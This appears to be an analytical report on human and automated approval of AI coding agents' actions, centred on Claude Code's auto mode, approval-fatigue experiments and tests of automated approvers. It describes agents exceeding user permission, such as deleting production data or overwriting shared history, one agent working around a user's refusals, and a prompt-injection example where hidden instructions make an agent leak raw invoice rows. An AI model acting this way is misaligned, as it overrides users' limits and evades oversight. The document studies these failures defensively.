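Anthropic changed the default from manual approval to auto mode but kept much of its advice about auto mode. Before the switch, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Careful users once got that review under the default settings, but now they have to switch to manual mode. In March, Anthropic also recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, but its later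 documentation lists isolation as optional.

Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. Yet a question would help with a vague request such as "clean up old branches." In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight.

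Asking the user a question is also of little use if the agent doesn't wait for the answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a release of 1 July that gave users about 60 seconds to respond before the agent could carry on without them, so anyone who stepped away briefly could miss the decision.

Other companies also let users avoid repeated prompts. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Codex and the terminal version of GitHub Copilot also let users approve an action once or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. Amazon's Kiro, by contrast, asks for authorisation by default. The pressure to reduce prompts therefore extends beyond Anthropic, but Anthropic's decision to make an automated approver the default should not be taken as representative of the industry.

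### Why prompts are expensive

Approval prompts are most disruptive when nobody is there to answer them. Vorwerck describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning Zhou found three pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code). With prompts on, the agent would have stopped for the night at its first request after Zhou went to bed.

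Zhou also runs three or four sessions at once. If four agents each ask for approval every five minutes, the engineer gets 48 requests an hour, and spending one minute on each leaves 12 minutes for everything else. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, so even brief interruptions add up. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default.

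Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode was optional for them when Anthropic collected the figure, so the difference may partly reflect who chose it. Such selection effects can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at one software company had been far more productive than their colleagues even before adopting them.

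Vendors have a direct financial interest in longer runs. At the same company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. All three companies sell the models or tools that would do the extra work.

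There is also a safety argument for removing prompts, because people who are tired of them may turn to bypass mode. Gusto, a business-software company, adopted auto mode partly because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypass mode. For engineers who would otherwise bypass the prompts, an automated approver adds a check.

The change of default does less for people who already use bypass mode, because anyone who starts a session in that mode or has made it their own default still gets it. At most, Claude Code asks them once whether to switch. The sessions that changed automatically belonged to people who had never chosen a mode and had been seeing prompts until then. Auto mode may well better protect those who were approving prompts without reading them, but those who were reading carefully lost a check unless they noticed the change and switched back.

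Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed switch back to manual review for particular work. An engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Zhou reviews anything that will go to another team. At Garner Health, a platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They choose what to check based on what could go wrong, as one would expect if Anthropic's favourable reading of the February data is right. But Anthropic picked these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they are unlikely to be typical.

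### Trust, habit or a deadline

The usage records don't show why somebody pressed "allow". For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Many of the survey questions allowed more than one answer.

Trust explains some approvals. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. An even larger share, 82.2%, were more willing to approve when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. These are sensible reasons to relax oversight, provided that the isolation works and the next task is similar to earlier ones.

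In other cases, people give up the approval step out of habit. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Of the respondents, 33.6% admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. The survey also found that 20.6% approved requests by default, though the two groups may overlap.

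Deadlines can override both. An interviewee with three hours to finish a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. These people may not have trusted the agent any more than usual. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information.

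Yet many people pay attention selectively. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 76.6% said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. Someone who approves a hundred harmless read requests and stops at a deletion could have a very high approval rate and still be reviewing well. This works only if people can recognize dangerous requests, and some look as routine as `python3 setup.py`.

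The survey also supports both readings of the February data. Of the respondents, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. But 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. The same person may do all of these, depending on the task.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. By that standard, "don't ask again" buttons are seriously flawed. A developer may press one on Friday to meet a deadline, and the rule will still apply on Monday, when they would have had time to read the request.

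Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried a different method, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. The interviewee had refused particular actions but may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

The interviews and survey are good evidence that all three motives exist, but they cannot establish how common each is. The participants were volunteers, recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

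### Less review of the finished work

Giving up approval prompts would matter less if people checked the finished work thoroughly. Nuro's engineers, for example, review the pull requests that their agents leave overnight. A study by He and colleagues examined what happened to such reviews at a company that pushed hard for more output.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimate that adopting and using the tools increased output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the rise occurred across all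 developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it was also due to AI.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that undid an earlier change did not rise. This is reassuring, because developers usually revert a change after finding something badly wrong with it, but review may still have weakened.

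The total number of pull requests had meanwhile grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. Applying the percentages to an initial 100 pull requests gives a rough idea of the change:

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Received a written comment in a human review | 39 | 65 |

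People reviewed more code changes than before and commented on more of them, but they could not keep up. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Faults could have increased without more reversions, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices the problem and decides to undo it, and teams that read less code may notice less. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code can also go unnoticed for months. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer by He and colleagues' estimate, faster than the 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than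 with a new feature. The researchers therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slower decline.

AI-written code was about as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and it received about 9% more human comments. Review dropped because the volume of work grew and the company decided to hand part of the checking to software, so carelessness among reviewers is not the obvious explanation.

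This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and finds a milder version of the same pattern. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Comments per thousand lines of code fell much further, and by June 2026 were at 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for the rest. Comments became rarer on both kinds of code, so the difference between AI-written and human-written changes cannot explain the whole decline, although the changes counted as human-written may include undetected AI use.

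Reviewing a pull request can only keep faulty code out of the product. It comes too late to prevent other harmful actions the agent took while working, such as deleting a colleague's branch, and the proposed code might show no trace of them.

### Agents outside programming

Anthropic's February sample covered about a million tool calls from its programming interface, the service other companies use to build on its models. Nearly half of the calls were for programming. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, but the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where a mistake would be harder to foresee. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

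Code is unusually easy to supervise after the fact because people can test it and restore an earlier version, which they can't do with an email sent to a customer. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. That share could grow as agents take on more office work, and the default that Anthropic began extending to its other apps in October would then apply to many more irreversible actions. But the usage and safety figures Anthropic published in support of auto mode came from Claude Code.

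## Experiments: how well people catch a dangerous action

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show how carefully people read the prompts, so experimenters have planted requests whose right answer they know. In three studies from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of the dangerous or unauthorised actions they were shown. The range is wide largely because the studies asked people to do quite different things.

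### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

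The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to rebuild the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Whatever got a command past auto mode apparently also made it harder for people to spot, so a second check adds less than the separate rates suggest.

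A different combination, in which every block became a prompt that a person could overrule, would do far worse. If people were no more careful than these testers, they would let through 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and the pair would stop only 137. People may well read a rare warning more closely than a routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test that. This matters because Claude Code goes back to ordinary prompts after repeated blocks.

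The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue with agents, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Sending people fewer prompts might undo the decline, but they would still approve most dangerous commands.

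Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Someone who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make each swap, or how many testers were in the late group.

Readers have good reason to be wary of the headline result. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the approver that did best, and published the numbers while announcing that this approver would become the default. Its article lists none of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. The article also leaves unclear how much the testers knew about commands, calling them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart.

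The testers also had no stake in the code. They might reasonably have thought that a destructive command in a throwaway environment would hurt nobody, while an engineer looking at their own company's database would probably refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful. The 13.6% refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often engineers refuse at work. Still, a stake in the code would have to raise that rate more than sixfold for people to match auto mode, which seems unlikely.

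Catch rates alone are also not enough to compare reviewers, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment. It also chose clear dangers, whereas *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

### Fatigue and automation bias before agents

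Norman Mackworth measured this kind of decline in the late 1940s, when he had people watch for rare signals and found that they missed many more within half an hour. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of code review, discusses his result alongside the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. Someone answering permission prompts faces both problems, because the watch is long and the alarm is nearly always false.

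According to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues, more than 90% of users click through browser warnings about insecure connections. But Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), who review the same literature in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, stress that a warning's design makes a large difference to whether users ignore it.

Warnings about agents seem to work better when they interrupt people, but most people still miss the attack. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with agents that a hidden attack had compromised. Of those who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd. The share was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with a dialog that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than anyone else. However, the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, and noticing something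 odd is easier than refusing it.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking things yourself. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary, describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. People with a warning aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without one. The estimate that a tester and auto mode would together stop 89.6% of commands depends on people checking just as carefully when the software is running. If they check less carefully, as the people in the simulator did, even the six extra catches could disappear.

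Fatigue is harder to show in real work, where reviewers' decisions can't be checked against known answers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

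Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, since reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the agents received updates during the study, which may have improved their code, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Without a measure of code quality, the study cannot show whether reviewers became habituated or were right to relax.

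### Letting users decide in advance

If people read prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when they aren't in the middle of a task. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study, meaning that the main analyses were fixed before data collection. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

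One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Their rules then applied automatically.

| | A prompt for every action | A model handles some actions | The user's own rules |
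|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat, though the results were similar among people assigned at random.

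The rules failed mostly because they left most decisions to later prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent 199 cases of overreach back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both unwanted actions without holding up any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

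It isn't clear why people who had written rules then approved more than people who hadn't. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much they blocked.

In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of the overreach. They therefore refused about 60%, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But some of the overreach in this study was harmless. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the overreach. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages.

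A better test is whether people's approvals matched their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in various situations. People in the rules group later received a total of 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions that they had individually said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

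Participants in the group with the model saw barely half as many prompts as the people who decided everything, and most of those prompts concerned overreach. They still approved slightly more of the overreach, at 46.1%, though the difference may be chance. There is no sign that removing harmless requests made people more careful with the rest, at least in a session too short for anyone to get very tired.

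### Showing what an action would complete

Even a careful reader can't catch a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues traced some of their reports of damaged files to prompts that left out the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command to clear out and rebuild a program. Its effect depends on files in the project, so the same command can be safe in one folder and destructive in another.

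Hossain and colleagues studied a harder case, in which every detail of the action looks fine and the danger lies in earlier steps. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

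They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny, six of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
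| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not flag this as a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the action with the instructions.

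The last two screens gave the same facts, but only one stated the consequence, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating it. After adjustment, volunteers approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often when the consequence was stated, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The improvement is plausible but unproven, and a study with 20 people per screen and no preregistration was unlikely to prove it.

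Supplying the missing facts seems to have reduced unsafe approvals more than stating the consequence did. They were 22.5 points lower with the full log than with the barest screen, but the log added both the user's instructions and the history, so it is unclear which helped. Stating the consequence made no difference when a violation ran through several linked steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such violations with either screen.

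Better screens take longer to read. An engineer whose four agents send 48 requests an hour would spend about 27 minutes of that hour on the consequence screen, compared with 13 on the most basic prompts. That is too much for routine commands, though perhaps not for payments or messages to outsiders. The screen also relies on software to work out the consequence. In a separate test, that software missed 7 of 120 violations and gave no clear result on 6 more. A reviewer who had come to trust the summaries might approve the missed violations with less thought than before.

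### Why people refuse so much more in some studies

A browser game helps explain the differences. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The game was not an academic study, and the players chose to take part, but they judged commands, as people did in Anthropic's experiment.

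| Study | How common the bad requests were | Requests per person | Who decided | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Varied, with over 50 for some | Paid testers | 14% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 7 in 18 | 18 | People outside the software industry | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest screen | 1 in 2 | 12 | Volunteers | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 1 in 2 | 12 | Volunteers | 76% |
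| scalex.dev's game | About 1 in 3 | About 10 | Players of a game about threats | About 66% |

Players of the game caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands they faced. Some of the gap must come from who took part, but it is hard to believe that paid testers were so much worse at recognising a destructive command. The players were looking for threats and the testers were trying to finish some coding, so the testers seem to have failed more from inattention than from lack of knowledge.

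Sensible people would also refuse less often when dangerous requests are rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the consequence screen refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests (76%) and 17 of 120 legitimate ones, so 84% of their refusals were right. At work, perhaps one request in a thousand would be dangerous. If the volunteers refused at the same rates there, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every dangerous one they received, and fewer than 1% of their refusals would be right. People would soon tire of this and start giving requests the benefit of the doubt, so they would refuse fewer than 76% of the dangerous ones.

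The short studies can't measure fatigue. Their participants answered at most 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50. A good result over 12 decisions therefore doesn't show that a screen would still work when people are tired.

People don't always read the relevant facts when they are shown them. Players of the game most often failed to catch `npm run analyze`, a command that runs a script stored in the project. The log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved the command. The players were under time pressure, as an engineer with a deadline is.

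An agent's recent performance also affects how well people check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills check an agent's finished code, some of which contained hidden faults. When the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but one correct task may be enough to make people less careful. Most agents go much longer than one task without an obvious mistake.

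In that study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Li and colleagues, however, found no advantage for experts. The results may be compatible, because knowing Python helps someone find a mistake in code but does not make them suspect the agent that wrote it.

The studies differ in all these respects at once, so their results don't show how much each difference contributes. An experiment that varied only how rare dangerous actions were, with the same screen and the same people, would be especially useful.

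### When an approval is informative

An approval is evidence that a request is safe if the same person would probably have refused a dangerous one. One measure of this is the share of dangerous requests that people approve divided by the share of harmless requests they approve. If this ratio is near 1, an approval is almost no evidence of safety.

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands and at most all of the harmless ones, so the ratio of the two approval rates is at least 0.86. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, at least about 1 in 1,160 of the commands such testers approve would be dangerous. With the barest screen used by Hossain and colleagues, the figure would be about 1 in 1,670, and with the consequence screen about 1 in 3,550. The last two figures overstate how well people would do, since they would be less alert if danger were that rare.

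After an accident, the log may show which engineer allowed the command. Under conditions like those in Anthropic's experiment, that entry is very weak evidence that anybody judged the command to be safe.

The experiments suggest that people catch dangerous actions more often when the screen shows what the action will affect and what the user originally allowed, and when they expect some requests to be bad. Approval gives little protection when the prompt shows only a command whose effect depends on an unopened file, or when it is the fiftieth prompt of the session. An "ask" rule doesn't fix either problem, because it only brings the prompt back later.

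Reviewers cannot reliably tell when they have stopped checking properly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a hidden fault rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it. Review time is therefore a better sign of proper checking than confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex.

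The same paper recommends that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it. Ordinary permission prompts usually break this rule, because the engineer who reads the prompt is the one waiting for the work. A colleague would have less reason to hurry, but would also know less about the task and would have to be interrupted. An organisation could test either kind of reviewer by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and counting the refusals.

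## Tests of automated approvers and fixed limits

Auto mode, the automated approver in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but many of an agent's mistakes look like ordinary work and are wrong only because the user wanted something else. If the approver misses one of those mistakes, the damage depends on what the agent's access allows.

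### How an automated approver decides

Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that would destroy something irreversibly, reach outside the environment the user trusts, or go beyond what the user asked for. Most actions skip these tests because the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A second model judges most of the rest. In Anthropic's March 2026 design, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

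That protection also means that if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the approver cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

The organisation also has to specify what auto mode should trust. By default, that is only the project folder and the servers already linked to it. Anthropic advises companies to list their other repositories, storage and internal websites in plain English, because auto mode otherwise blocks routine work such as writing to a team's cloud storage. Companies have to update the list as their infrastructure changes, and a developer's personal exceptions can override some of the company's rules.

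After a block, the agent can look for another way to do the job. Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so in Anthropic's current version the action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

### What the error rates mean in practice

An approver can block a harmless action, which is a false positive, or allow a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless actions that it blocks, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of all harmful actions that it allows.

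In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, measured on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. Auto mode reaches these figures in two stages. A quick filter, which Anthropic tuned to block too much, flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are overreaching:

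| Expected mistakes | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 20 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The second stage avoids about 800 wrong blocks but lets through about two more overreaching actions. That trade seems reasonable if both actions are minor, but not if either deletes a customer database. Even with both stages, only about 17 of the 57 blocks would be correct, because overreach is rare.

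The 17% is also a very rough estimate, because it represents about nine misses in a sample of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which in the example means two to six missed actions. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", and the approver took this as consent to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

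False positives can also make an approver look more useful than it is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Without knowing how many of Gusto's blocks were correct, nobody can tell how much protection they provided.

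### Attacks and flagged sessions

Anthropic published further results in August, when it made auto mode the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the approver, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the approver missed fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make this a fair test of whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

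Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the approver had almost no attacks to stop. The test is more informative about the approver in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI updated its approver shortly before Anthropic published the results.

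In August, Anthropic reported results from real sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

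Anthropic let users choose between the two modes instead of assigning them at random, which weakens what would otherwise be excellent evidence. It also advised users to keep manual approval for high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice did their most dangerous work in manual mode, where a mistake was more likely to count as serious.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison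 gives some reassurance that auto mode wasn't causing many serious accidents, but it cannot show that switching from manual to auto mode would more than halve the risk.

### When the user leaves the limits unsaid

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks that leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, including cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. The approver never examined file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded permission and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

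In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to test the approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese programming agent (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The approvers allowed 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. Claude Code's approver blocked the most unauthorised actions, 46%, but it also blocked 37% of the authorised ones, and the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

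Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, while the researchers' answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. No approver could have known those rules, though a cautious one could have asked.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the approvers judge the same actions again:

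| | Unauthorised actions allowed, original request | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of mistake fell sharply, whereas tightening an approver normally reduces one and increases the other. Using a stronger model did not achieve this. In Codex, the stronger model allowed slightly more of the unauthorised actions. In Claude Code, the number of unauthorised actions allowed fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the detailed check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

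Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the approvers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an unauthorised action, and Claude Code completed 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%. For an organisation, the cheapest improvement may be to have people state what an agent is allowed to access or change. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. An engineer writing such a sentence at work would still have the difficulty of specifying what a task needs.

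An approver may also fail to enforce stated limits. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and allowed 16 of them. Most of its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

### Can a check be trusted if its answers vary?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, objected to auto mode when it came out in March. He was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they can produce different answers for the same input. He wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

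Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 unauthorised actions to Claude Code's approver three times, and it allowed 13, then 10, then 16 of them. A single test would have given an administrator a poor idea of how the approver would decide the next time.

Variation alone doesn't make a check bad, since a fixed rule can allow the same harmful command every time. The advantage of a fixed rule is that an administrator can work out beforehand what it permits, whereas a model's miss rate is measured on past cases and may not apply to new ones. This difference matters most for attacks, because attackers look for cases the test left out.

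By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. His *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) describes a working attack on auto mode that an outside researcher reported that month.

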